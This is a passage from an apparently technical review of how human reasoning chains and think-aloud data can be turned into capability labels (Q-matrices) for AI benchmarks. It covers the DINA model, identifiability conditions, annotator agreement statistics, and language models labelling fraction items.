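Researchers can also test reports by using them to predict what people do. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* (2025) used 44,038 transcripts of people thinking aloud as they chose between risky options. A language model given the transcripts predicted the choices more accurately than classic cognitive models and neural networks did. The transcripts therefore contain information about the choices that the older methods miss. But a transcript may predict a choice without showing the reasons for it, as when someone says only that the safe option looks better.

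In a smaller study, *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote small programs to explain how each of 72 people chose between gambles. It worked either from the choices alone or from the choices and think-aloud transcripts. With the transcripts, the programs fitted new choices better on average, and for 69.4% of people the best program used a different kind of mechanism from the best one based on choices alone. For example, the program based on choices alone might compare the options' gains, losses and probabilities directly, while the one that also used transcripts combined them within each option before comparing the options.

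This result supports the basic case for human chains, but some of the changes counted in the 69.4% may come from randomness in the search. Xie and colleagues do not report how often two searches based only on choices would produce different results.

*Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026) found that the reasons people gave in free text agreed with their choices in 95% of trials. The reasons depended more on the structure of the problem than on who was choosing. This suggests that an item tends to draw similar reasons from different people, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to label items. These findings don't fully answer Nisbett and Wilson, because their participants also gave reasons that fitted their choices and that other people shared.

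Researchers can also record attention directly instead of relying only on what people say. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied people who compared two chatbot responses and chose the more helpful one. The text stayed blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could estimate what each person read and for how long. They collected three judgements on each of 1,000 items.

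Annotators returned to earlier text in 54% of trials, most often in the response they eventually chose. They skipped more of the response they rejected, usually towards its end. Each annotator also picked a reason from a short list, such as "More Accurate", but no option could show that someone had stopped reading halfway through. Annotators who disagreed with each other switched between the two responses more often, which may be a sign of hesitation.

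Uncovering text with a mouse is less natural than ordinary reading, and it shows where a person looked but not how they interpreted the text. A reading record would be most useful as a check on a benchmark chain. For instance, if an annotator cites a sentence they never uncovered, something is wrong with the chain.

### What a written solution leaves out

The annotators of GAIA and Minerva-Ego wrote chains for their own questions, so they could set out a correct solution without having to find it. Their chains may explain the answers accurately but still be poor records of what someone else would have to do. Four kinds of step are especially likely to be missing.

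Solving a problem involves search, because the solver has to think of a step before carrying it out. In the Game of 24 study, 29 problems could be solved only with division. People solved 20% of these, compared with 59% of the other problems, and 47% of those who failed them never tried division. A researcher would label a written solution to one of these problems "division" because it contains that step. But many of the people who failed may have been able to divide and never thought of doing so.

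Working backwards can also be missing from a recorded chain. A player who thinks "I need a 3 and an 8" may write down the same final equation as one who found it by trial and error. Players solved 65% of problems when they set one such subgoal and 53% when they set none, although the difference shrank or disappeared when other models coded the transcripts. In GAIA, the abilities missing from the recorded chains probably include choosing where to look and judging which search results to ignore.

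**Dead ends.** The finished solution to the invented problem above is 8 × 4 − 6 − 2 = 24. It omits the player's first attempt and the moment when the player saw that this attempt would leave two numbers unused. A researcher who reads only the equation would label multiplication and subtraction, but would miss the ability to notice and abandon a failing approach and the ability to remember what has already been tried. The hockey example from MINERVA is an exception because it includes a corrected count.

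**Perception.** The Minerva-Ego chain about lemons records that the user started on a second lemon, but not how the rater told it from the first or followed it as hands moved in front of it. On Ericsson and Simon's account, the rater probably couldn't have reported this even while watching. Researchers can still apply a broad label such as "object recognition", but they can't determine from the chain whether the difficult part was separating the lemon from its background or tracking it over time. Recording the rater's eye movements would narrow this down somewhat.

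**Automatic knowledge.** P-FOLIO's annotators may not have been aware of using some of the premises they left out. People also use much of their knowledge of language and everyday life without noticing. For example, the GAIA question about acne requires a solver to understand that people "enrolled" in a trial are its participants, but annotators are unlikely to write that down. These omissions matter when testing an AI system, which may lack knowledge that every human solver takes for granted. Experts can make the problem worse because they have more automatic knowledge in their field. Chains from a few capable beginners would show some of the steps that experts no longer notice.

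Many of the missing steps would appear if people who didn't know the answer thought aloud while solving the items. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) did this with 30 problems that required no special expertise. It had 1,346 usable transcripts from 236 people, and 836 of the transcripts ended in a wrong answer. Failed attempts can show which step was difficult, but a benchmark that publishes only correct solutions has no record of them.

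Educational test developers already have a routine for collecting such transcripts. *Gathering Response Process Data for a Problem-Solving Measure through Whole-Class Think Alouds* (Bostic, Sondergeld and colleagues, 2021) describes think-aloud sessions with 12 third-grade pupils. Each pupil tried a practice problem and then worked through three or four mathematics problems in about 20 minutes. The researcher gave no help and spoke mainly to remind silent pupils to keep talking. The team later tried the method with whole classes, where pupils performed about as well and needed less encouragement to share their thoughts.

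For some benchmarks, having people think aloud would add little solving time. GAIA's validators already attempt every new question, and thinking aloud added about 6% to response times in the Game of 24. Someone would still have to transcribe and code the recordings, though language models can now do much of that work. Olympiad problems would be harder to study this way because people tend to stop talking when they are thinking hardest, so the transcripts would probably have the least detail at the most difficult steps.

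## Turning recorded steps into capability labels

To find out what a whole benchmark tests, researchers have to translate many human reasoning chains, each in its author's own words, into the same short list of abilities. Educational testers worked out how to do this for school subjects. Their best-known example is a set of fraction problems for middle-school students. These problems are far simpler than most AI benchmark items, which makes it easier to see where a label comes from and how it can go wrong.

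### The labelling procedure

The researcher starts with an item, one or more chains that reach its correct answer, and a fixed list of abilities with a definition of each. The procedure has four stages:

1. Split each chain into steps.
2. Mark each step with every ability on the list that the solver used in it. Mark it "other" if there is none, as when the solver copies out the final answer.
3. Give the chain a 1 for each ability that appears in at least one step and a 0 for each of the rest. This produces a row of 1s and 0s.
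4. Compare the rows from different solvers and combine them into labels for the item.

Take the problem 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 and a list of four abilities: subtracting fractions, simplifying, separating whole numbers from fractions, and borrowing, which means turning one whole into a fraction because the first fraction is too small. Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, give a standard solution, which gets these marks:

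| Step | Abilities used |
|---|---|
| 4 4/12 = 3 16/12 | Borrowing |
| 3 16/12 − 2 7/12 = 1 9/12 | Separating whole numbers, subtracting fractions |
| 1 9/12 = 1 3/4 | Simplifying |

All four abilities appear, so the row is 1, 1, 1, 1. The annotator must be able to give a step more than one mark, because the second step involves both separating and subtracting, and a single mark would leave one of them unrecorded.

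Another solver might turn both numbers into improper fractions, in which the top number is larger than the bottom one:

| Step | Abilities used |
|---|---|
| 4 4/12 = 52/12 and 2 7/12 = 31/12 | Other |
| 52/12 − 31/12 = 21/12 | Subtracting fractions |
| 21/12 = 1 9/12 = 1 3/4 | Simplifying |

This solver never borrows. In the order subtract, simplify, separate, borrow, the row is now 1, 1, 0, 0. Even the third entry depends on how the list is worded, because Zhang, Jin and Xue define separating whole numbers to include converting improper fractions. Under their definition, the last step would count as separating, and the row would be 1, 1, 1, 0.

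According to *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, Almond and colleagues, 2013), Klein and colleagues identified both methods in 1981 by analysing how middle-school students solved such problems. They called converting to improper fractions Method A and the separate-and-borrow approach Method B.

The Method A row leaves out the skill needed for the method's first step, converting mixed numbers to improper fractions. That step was marked "other" only because whoever wrote the list of abilities had Method B in mind. As a result, Method A looks like an easier version of Method B that needs two fewer abilities. Adding the conversion as a fifth ability would give Method B the row 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and Method A the row 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Researchers should therefore read the steps marked "other" before discarding them. If the same kind of step keeps appearing there, the list probably lacks an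 ability.

### What goes on the list, and what counts as using it

If the only ability on the list were "arithmetic", every fraction problem would get the same label, and nobody could use the list to explain why a student solves 6/7 − 4/7 but not 4 4/12 − 2 7/12. A very detailed list allows too many combinations of abilities. If a person either has or lacks each ability, K abilities give 2^K possible combinations, so four abilities give 16, and the twelve skills on Minerva-Ego's list for kitchen videos give 4,096. To find out how common each combination is, researchers have to work it out from people's answers, and few benchmarks have enough items to do that for thousands of combinations.

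The right amount of detail also depends on the claim the labels are meant to test. For a benchmark of "visual reasoning", the list must at least separate recognising an object from drawing a conclusion about it. If the list had only one entry for "vision", the labels could not show that the items require only recognition.

The columns can also represent mistakes. In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a 26-question thermodynamics test whose wrong options correspond to known misconceptions, such as the belief that metals are naturally colder than other materials. A student's wrong answer can therefore indicate which misconception they hold, whereas most AI benchmarks treat all wrong answers alike.

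The annotator also needs a rule for steps where the solver considers an operation but doesn't perform it. In 4 4/11 − 2 7/11 = 1 8/11, a careful solver checks whether 8/11 can be simplified and sees that it can't. Zhang, Jin and Xue's instructions were to mark an ability only if the step performs the operation, so this check would not count as simplifying. But someone who didn't understand simplifying couldn't make the check reliably. The rule makes marking more consistent but misses some abilities that solvers use.

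Marks can also depend on the answer key. For 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, people who work in twelfths have to simplify their answer only if the key accepts 1 3/4 but not 1 9/12.

### Yes-or-no labels, counts and levels

A label of 1 shows that solvers used an ability, but not how much of it they needed. Counting three lemons and forty passing cars would both get a 1 for counting, though the cars are much easier to miscount.

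Researchers could instead count the steps that used each ability, but like GAIA's step counts, these counts change when an annotator merges or divides steps. Yes-or-no labels are more robust, because merging two steps leaves the row unchanged as long as the merged step keeps both sets of marks. Researchers could also use a scale, such as 0 for no counting, 1 for up to five objects and 2 for more. A scale gives more information about difficulty, but researchers have to define every level for every ability, and annotators have more chances to disagree.

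Levels are most useful when one ability builds on another. Mislevy and colleagues found that students had to be able to separate whole numbers before they could borrow, so they replaced the two yes-or-no abilities with one three-level variable: neither ability, separating only, and both. This ruled out borrowing without separating.

### Combining chains that take different routes

Suppose five people solve 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, three by borrowing and two by converting to improper fractions. There are three common ways to combine their rows, here with the original list of four abilities and the narrow definition of separating:

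| Rule | An ability gets a 1 if | Row for the item |
|---|---|---|
| Union | At least one solver used it | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Majority | At least half of the solvers used it | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Intersection | Every solver used it | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

If one of the borrowers had converted instead, the majority row would have changed to 1, 1, 0, 0, although the problem would be the same. A majority row thus depends on the people in the sample as well as the item. It can even show a combination of abilities that nobody used. Suppose one person answers a question by searching the web and reading a table, a second by searching and doing a calculation, and a third by reading a table in an attached file and doing a calculation. Two of the three people used each ability, so the majority row marks all three abilities as required, but nobody used more than two.

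The union overstates what any one solver needs. The intersection comes closest to identifying the necessary abilities, but it depends on which routes are in the sample, and adding solvers can only shrink it. For example, a shopkeeper might solve the fraction problem by counting up. Adding 5/12 to 2 7/12 gives 3, adding another 1 4/12 gives 4 4/12, and the two amounts added total 1 9/12, or 1 3/4. This solver arguably never subtracts one fraction from another. Adding this chain to the other five would leave simplifying as the only ability common to all six.

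It is usually better to keep a separate row for each route and record how many people took it. A record that three people borrowed and two converted supports a claim about what people do, and readers can still compute the union or intersection of the rows. A single combined row is convenient for statistics, but it should come with the rule used to combine the routes.

### The Q-matrix and its coding conventions

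Stacking the rows for all the items gives a table called a Q-matrix, with a row for each item and a column for each ability. As Gu and Xu (2017) note in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, the idea comes from Kikumi Tatsuoka, who proposed it in a 1983 article on diagnosing students' misconceptions. Tatsuoka also collected the fraction data that researchers still use to test new methods. These are five of the problems, as Mislevy and colleagues code them:

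| Item | Subtract fractions | Simplify | Separate whole numbers | Borrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/7 − 4/7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 4/5 − 3 2/5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 7/8 − 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 3/5 − 4/5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A teacher can use such a table to infer abilities from answers. Mislevy and colleagues describe a student who got most problems right but failed where simplifying was necessary. A total score would have shown only that the student missed a few questions. Without the student's answers, their model gave a 62% chance that the student could simplify, the rate for the whole group. With the answers, that chance fell to 6%, while the chance that the student could subtract fractions rose from 88% to nearly 100%.

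In the table, the row for 3 7/8 − 2 has a 1 for subtracting fractions, even though a solver can take 2 from 3 and leave the 7/8 alone. In the Q-matrix of eight abilities in *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026), the same item has a 1 only for separating the whole number. These entries could both be deliberate, because there are two conventions for filling in a Q-matrix. One labels an item by its type, so any problem about subtracting mixed numbers gets a 1 for subtracting fractions, while the other labels it by the operations its particular numbers require.

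Zhang, Jin and Xue illustrate the difference with 4 4/12 − 2, which equals 2 4/12, or 2 1/3:

| Convention | Subtract fractions | Simplify | Separate whole numbers | Borrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By item type | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| By operation performed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Labels from human chains follow the second convention, since a chain records operations. Labels from experts who read only the question often follow the first. For example, Minerva-Ego's question about the mat is a cause-and-effect question by type, but its chain mostly records perception. Benchmarks are generally named after types of question, so labels under the two conventions will tend to differ most for items that don't need the ability in the benchmark's name. Anyone who compares two sets of labels should first check that both follow the same convention.

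### Predicting answers with the DINA model

A Q-matrix becomes testable when researchers combine it with a rule that predicts who will answer correctly. One of the simplest rules is the DINA model, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate":

P(correct) = (1 − s)^η · g^(1 − η)

Here η (eta) is 1 if the solver has every ability with a 1 in the item's row, and 0 otherwise. The slip rate s is the chance that someone with all those abilities gets the item wrong. The guess rate g is the chance that someone who lacks at least one of them gets it right. Because any positive number to the power of 0 is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − s when η is 1 and to g when η is 0.

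Suppose s = 0.1 and g = 0.2 for the problem 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, whose Method B row is 1, 1, 1, 1. Someone with all four abilities has a 90% chance of a correct answer. Someone who can do everything except borrow has η = 0, so their chance is 0.9⁰ × 0.2¹ = 20%, the same as for someone with none of the four abilities. The "and" in the model's name refers to the requirement to have every ability in the row.

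Now suppose the person who can't borrow competently converts to improper fractions instead. The right row for this person has a 0 for borrowing, so η is 1 and the chance of success is 90% if the slip rate is the same. The model's prediction of 20% is therefore 70 percentage points too low.

The same error distorts conclusions about the solver. Suppose we know that someone has the first three abilities, and we start with even odds that they can borrow. After one correct answer, the model's probability that they can borrow is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. After three correct answers to such problems, it is 99%. A solver who always converts and can't borrow will therefore soon appear almost certain to be able to borrow.

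A high estimated guess rate sometimes reveals the problem. If half of the people who can't borrow use Method A, their overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. People don't guess the right answer to an open-ended fraction problem 55% of the time, so researchers who get such an estimate should check the chains again for another route.

Mislevy and colleagues avoided the difficulty by analysing only the 325 students who appeared to use Method B. For 4 1/3 − 2 4/3, they estimated that 87% of students with the necessary abilities would succeed, compared with 9% of the others. These estimates separate the two groups much more sharply than the 80% and 20% they had initially assumed, which suggests that the DINA rule works well when everyone uses the method that the Q-matrix describes. Other analyses, such as *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022), use the answers of 536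 students. If that larger group includes users of Method A, a Q-matrix row based on Method B is wrong for them.

Treating each ability as either mastered or not may also be too strict. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* allows students to have partly mastered an ability. Its estimated slip rates were generally lower than those of the ordinary DINA model on all 20 fraction problems, and its guess rates were lower on all but one. Some apparent slips and lucky guesses may therefore come from half-learned abilities. But a more flexible model would probably attribute fewer answers to slips and guesses anyway, so the lower rates alone are not strong evidence of partial mastery.

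### When one ability can make up for another

In other models, a strength in one ability can offset a weakness in another. The extreme case is DINO, which replaces the "and" with an "or", so any one of the listed abilities is enough. With the same slip and guess rates, the person who can't borrow has a 90% chance of answering correctly under DINO. But so does someone who can only simplify fractions, which makes no sense for this problem.

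An additive model lies in between. If each of the four abilities raises the chance of success by the same amount, from 20% with none to 90% with all, then each adds 17.5 points and the person who can't borrow has a 72.5% chance. G-DINA, the most general model in common use, allows a different chance of success for every combination of the required abilities, so an item that requires four has 16 separate probabilities.

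An additive rule may suit reading better than arithmetic, since a reader who doesn't know a word can often work it out from the surrounding sentences. *The selection of cognitive diagnostic models for a reading comprehension test* compared five models on an English reading test and found that an additive one fitted about as well as G-DINA. Many AI benchmark items probably resemble reading in this way. For example, a system that misreads a chart label may recover the value from the text below.

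None of these rules accurately describes the two fraction methods. Converting to improper fractions is a complete alternative to borrowing, with its own required abilities, rather than a way to make up for part of it. It is more accurate to keep a row for each method and set η to 1 if the solver has every ability in at least one row. Psychometricians call this a multiple-strategy model, and it needs the separate rows that a union or majority rule discards.

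### When a Q-matrix can tell abilities apart

Even a correct Q-matrix may not be enough to work out which abilities a person has. Suppose one problem requires only subtracting fractions and another requires both subtracting and borrowing. A student who can't subtract will fail both, apart from lucky guesses, whether or not they can borrow. We can't tell from their answers whether they can borrow, and testing more students wouldn't help.

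Gu and Xu proved exactly when this kind of problem disappears under the DINA model. Their result covers the slip rates, the guess rates and the share of people with each combination of abilities. The answers determine all of these if and only if the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

1. Every ability has at least one item that requires it and nothing else.
2. At least three items require each ability.
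3. After setting aside one single-ability item for each ability, no two abilities have the same pattern of 1s and 0s across the remaining items.

The third condition is the least obvious. Gu and Xu simulated a test with two abilities and ten items, in which the first two items each required one ability and the other eight required both. They set every guess rate to 0.20 and generated answers for 100,000 people. Guess rates of 0.32 and 0.05 for the first two items fitted the answers exactly as well as the true rates did, with small changes in the estimated number of people who had each ability. Changing the items can fix this, for instance by adding some that need only one ability.

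The fraction problems fail the first condition. Of the eight abilities in the matrix, only subtracting numerators and separating whole numbers ever appear alone in a row. Because 19 of the 20 problems require subtracting numerators, the answers of a student who can't do it reveal almost nothing about the other abilities. This helps explain why students who get every problem wrong are often classified as having most of the abilities, a result Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2013) discuss in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*. With so little evidence in the answers, the model relies on its assumptions about how common each ability is.

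Researchers can check these conditions before anyone takes the test, because the conditions concern only the Q-matrix. An AI benchmark's design can violate them. Minerva-Ego's raters had to write questions that required at least two of its twelve skills, so if the raters' labels are right, no question tests a skill alone. This rule makes the questions harder to answer by simple recognition, but under the DINA model it also prevents the scores from fully separating the skills.

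A benchmark developer can often write the missing items. "Write 4 4/12 as 3 and some number of twelfths" tests borrowing without subtraction, although it still involves separating the whole number. When one ability depends on another, as borrowing does on separating, it may be impossible to test the first alone. Gu and Xu's conditions may then be stricter than necessary, because their proof assumes that every combination of abilities occurs in the population.

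When researchers can't add items, they can report broader groups instead of individual abilities. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying group the combinations of abilities that lead to the same expected answers. In one of their examples, with three items and three abilities, the eight possible combinations fall into five groups. The answers can show which group a person probably belongs to, but any finer classification depends on prior assumptions.

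Some researchers try to estimate the Q-matrix from the answers, without chains or experts. This also requires suitable items. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) shows that, under the DINA model, estimation fails if any ability is required by only one item. Even when the answers determine a column of 1s and 0s, somebody still has to work out which ability it represents.

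### Li and Suen's Q-matrix for a reading test

Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026) point out in *Curriculum Brain* that people have built Q-matrices by hand, from expert judgement or solvers' verbal reports. But Zhang, Cheng and colleagues warn that experts tend to overlook prerequisites and misconceptions that are no longer visible to them, much as experienced solvers leave automatic steps out of their chains.

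Li and Suen combined both sources in a 2013 study of the reading section of the Michigan English Language Assessment Battery. The section has four passages, each with five multiple-choice questions. They drafted a matrix from earlier research, students' think-aloud transcripts and expert ratings, then revised it using the answers of a large group of test takers. For the revision, they used the fusion model, in which each missing skill lowers the chance of a correct answer by its own factor.

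Fan, Bialo and Li (2026), in *The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices*, describe how the experts worked. There were four of them, all advanced doctoral students in education or applied linguistics with long experience of teaching English reading to second-language learners. A training session introduced them to the test, a model of how people read and the coding scheme. Each then read the passages alone, decided which of five skills every question required and wrote down the evidence for each decision. The final matrix has this pattern:

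| Skill | Questions that require it | Questions that require only it |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 11 | 1 |
| Syntax | 5 | 0 |
| Extracting explicit information | 8 | 5 |
| Connecting and synthesising | 7 | 2 |
| Making inferences | 3 | 0 |

All three inference questions also require vocabulary. A reader who draws inferences well but has a weak vocabulary would probably miss them, so the test is a poor measure of that reader's inference skills. Under the DINA model, the matrix would not meet Gu and Xu's first condition for either inference or syntax.

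Nine of the 20 questions have a 0 for vocabulary, although nobody can answer a reading question without knowing most of its words. A 0 must therefore mean that a question demands no more vocabulary than nearly all test takers have. This is sensible for testing people who already read some English, because an ability that everyone has can't explain differences in their scores. It is riskier for testing an AI system, because a question marked 0 may still require an ability that the system lacks.

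Alavi and Ranjbaran (2018) used a similar procedure in *Constructing and Validating a Q-Matrix for Cognitive Diagnostic Analysis*, with seven expert raters, 13 students who thought aloud and the answers of 1,986 test takers. In both studies, the researchers used the think-alouds to help suggest which skills a question requires, and checked those suggestions against the much larger set of answers. A few transcripts per question can reveal a skill the experts overlooked, but they can't show how common a way of solving the question is among the thousands of people who take the test.

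*Detecting native language group differences at the subskills level of reading* later used a Q-matrix for the Michigan test to compare speakers of East Asian and Romance languages. The comparison relies on both groups needing the same skills for each question. But a Spanish speaker may recognise an English word from its Latin root while a Korean speaker has to infer it from context, and the question would then need a different Q-matrix row for each of them.

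## How far annotators and language models agree on the labels

A Q-matrix is of little use if its 1s and 0s depend on who filled it in. To check whether they do, researchers have two or more annotators label the same items independently and measure how often the labels match. Language models now do some of this labelling, so researchers also compare the models' labels with experts' labels.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and correlation

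The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It can be very misleading when a label is rare. Suppose annotators A and B go through 100 items and decide whether each one requires causal reasoning:

| | B marks the item | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A marks the item | 1 | 4 |
| A doesn't | 4 | 91 |

They agree on 92 of the 100 items, but 91 of those are items neither of them marked. They agree on only one of the nine items that at least one of them marked.

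Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Each annotator marks 5% of the items. If they marked items at random, both would mark an item 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and neither would mark it 0.95 × 0.95 of the time. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is the sum of these, 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each annotator had marked 50 items and they had still disagreed on eight, kappa would have been 0.84.

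The expert Q-matrix for the thermodynamics test that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues studied links questions to misconceptions and has a 1 in only 76 of 884 entries. Counting only the labels that each model gave with high confidence, Llama-3.1-8B matched 88% of the entries and GPT-5 matched 90%. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.43 for GPT-5. A matrix with no 1s would have matched 91% of the entries, with a kappa of 0.

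Kappa can be negative even when raw agreement is high. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, two sets of ratings were identical 78.6% of the time but had a kappa of −0.11, because nearly all the ratings fell into one category. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw in kappa. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa's estimate of chance agreement treats every rating as random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard to measure anything reliably in a group that hardly varies.

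In the causal reasoning example, kappa is 0.16, while Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, would be 0.91. Kappa is more informative for capability labels because there is almost no evidence that the two annotators can recognise an item that requires causal reasoning. The best remedy is to give them more items that might require it.

Researchers measure agreement among three or more annotators with Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha also allows for missing labels and can treat a small disagreement on a scale as less serious than a large one. Researchers must also decide how to treat refusals to label. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of models that diagnose pupils' mistakes in mathematics, keeps "not applicable" as an ordinary label, because judging that there is too little evidence for a diagnosis is itself a decision. The same reasoning applies to steps marked "other".

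Correlation measures whether two annotators' ratings rise and fall together. If A rates the counting in four items as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and B rates it as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect although they never agree. In a study of Thai bar exam essays, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), one pair of examiners had a rank correlation of 0.55 but a kappa of 0.38, even with partial credit for near misses. Correlation is good enough for ordering items by difficulty, but not when each level has a definition, such as "more than five objects to count".

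### The ARC labelling study of 2018

One of the earlier attempts to label an AI benchmark in this way used the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice science questions from school tests that is unrelated to the ConceptARC puzzles. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), the benchmark's developers gave what they called a "rough atlas" of the knowledge and reasoning involved. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) tried to make this more systematic. It defined seven types of knowledge, such as definitions and basic facts, and nine types of reasoning, such as comparison, analogy and "multi-hop" reasoning, which combines at least two facts.

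Ten annotators took part, and 192 questions received labels from at least three of them. Annotators could give several labels in order of importance, but the kappas use only the first:

| | Questions on which all annotators agreed | Published kappa | Kappa from the published counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of knowledge | 64 of 192 | 0.342 | 0.34 |
| Type of reasoning | 27 of 192 | −0.683 | about 0.21 |

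The published figure for reasoning must be a mistake, since Fleiss' kappa can't fall below −0.5 with three annotators, and the limit is closer to zero with more. Boratko and colleagues concluded that their annotators agreed on reasoning no more often than chance, but judging by the counts, they seem to have agreed somewhat more often than that, though still poorly.

Boratko and colleagues suspected that annotators had often chosen the same labels but ranked them differently. This may partly explain the disagreement, but the list of reasoning types also made it hard to choose which one to rank first. The same question can make no sense without its answer options ("question logic"), require more than one fact ("multi-hop") and require calculation ("algebraic").

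The record includes the annotators' searches and the sentences they found relevant, but not their reasoning. So when two annotators disagreed, nobody can tell whether they solved the question differently or gave different labels to the same solution.

### Why annotators disagree, and what guidelines can fix

Annotators can disagree on a label because they solved the question by different routes. One ARC question asks how giant redwoods change energy, and the answer is that they turn solar energy into chemical energy. A solver who finds a sentence stating this about trees only has to match the wording, while one who finds that plants do this, and separately that trees are plants, needs multi-hop reasoning. Each label is correct for its own route. It is better to have two annotators label the same reasoning chain than to have guidelines tell them to assume one route, which would raise agreement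 only by discarding the other. If the annotators agree on each chain but the labels differ between chains, the question has more than one route.

Annotators can agree on what happened but divide it into steps differently. In *Automatic Detection of Causality in Requirement Artifacts* (2021), annotators marked causes and effects in software requirements. They agreed 76% of the time on whether a sentence had a single cause or a single effect, and at least 84% of the time in the other categories. The suggested reason for the lower figure is that some annotators split a cause into several smaller ones. Researchers can fix most of this by defining a step in the guidelines, or they can divide the chain before anyone labels it.

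**Unclear categories.** When two language models sorted 74 exam questions for *LearnOpt* (2026), they agreed on 67.6%, with a kappa of 0.51. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, which suggests that the definitions overlapped. In the Thai study, three of the 15 answers depended on a point that the regulations don't settle, and without those three the human examiners agreed about as well as the language models did. Guidelines help most with this cause of disagreement, because they can state which category applies in a borderline case. But annotators will agree just as well on an arbitrary rule as on a sensible one if the rule is clear.

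Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them has missed something. In *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, Hwang, Kim and Lee (2026) had three experts record how many sentences of a passage a reader needs to judge a statement, and how far the statement's wording differs from the passage. All three agreed on both labels for only 53% of the 898 items. Hwang and colleagues attribute some of the disagreements to oversights, such as an annotator missing a subtle paraphrase. Better guidelines do little to prevent oversights. Second readings help more, as does asking annotators to point to their evidence, which these experts had to do.

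A single kappa combines all four causes of disagreement, so a developer who sees a kappa of 0.4 and rewrites the guidelines may be trying to remove real differences between solvers.

### Reasoning-Trace Analysis

Zhang, Jin and Xue tested whether labelled steps help language models fill in a Q-matrix. In their method, Reasoning-Trace Analysis, a model solves each item and applies the labelling procedure from the previous section to its own steps. The results therefore cover models labelling their own reasoning, not human chains.

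The first test used ten variations on the fraction problem 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, all requiring the same four abilities. DeepSeek v4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 solved all ten and labelled all four abilities each time. GPT-4o mini solved only five but labelled all four abilities in eight of the ten. In the other two, it performed the unlabelled operation within a step that it had labelled as something else. It can evidently name the operations a problem requires while getting the arithmetic wrong.

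A model that always listed all four abilities would have scored perfectly on this test. Zhang, Jin and Xue therefore added six problems that lacked at least one of the abilities. The models matched 23 or 24 of the 24 entries, whereas always listing all four abilities would have matched 15.

The main test used 11 fraction items and an established expert Q-matrix with 44 entries. Each model filled in the matrix both from labelled steps and directly, without writing out a solution. Three models ran at three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is) and Kimi at one. The researchers ran each combination of model, method and temperature 100 times, which produced 2,000 matrices. They then combined each set of 100 by majority vote and compared the result with the expert matrix.

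| | From labelled steps | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that match the expert matrix | .809 | .877 |
| Items on which all four entries match | .364 | .564 |
| Entries that changed at least once in 100 runs | .409 | .248 |
| Runs that gave the most common matrix | .044 | .540 |

The difference is about three matching entries out of 44, and it varied by model. GPT-4o mini did better with steps, while Claude Haiku 4.5 matched 91% of entries directly and only 70% to 73% with steps. Percentage agreement is misleading here too, this time because the labels are common. In the expert matrix, 32 of the 44 entries are 1s, so a matrix of all 1s would match 73%. At the middle temperature, Haiku's step labels matched no more entries than the all-1s matrix, but their kappa, calculated from the published counts, was 0.45, so they did contain some information. For the other three models, kappa was between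 0.62 and 0.73 at the corresponding settings.

The labels from steps were also less stable than the direct labels. The last row of the table exaggerates the difference, because the step method needs 11 responses to produce a matrix and the direct method needs only one. The third row is a fairer comparison, though an entry that changed once in 100 runs counts as much as one that changed half the time. Wrong answers don't explain the instability, since three of the models answered at least 98% of the items correctly. Stable labels can still differ from the experts' labels. At the two lower temperatures, Haiku gave the same direct matrix in all 100 runs, and four of its entries differed from the expert matrix.

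Zhang, Jin and Xue then read the steps behind the disagreements in one set of runs for each model. Of 32 differences from the expert matrix, 29 were abilities that the model had left out. Sixteen of these omissions came from four "simplifying" entries that all four models missed, partly because the experts had labelled types of item while the models had labelled operations, and partly because a rule in the prompt excluded merely checking a result. When the researchers removed the labelling rules from Haiku's prompt, most of the affected entries changed back. Some of the remaining differences came from operations that the models had combined with another step, and a few from operations that the expert solution didn't need. Unclear categories and step boundaries caused much of the disagreement in this study.

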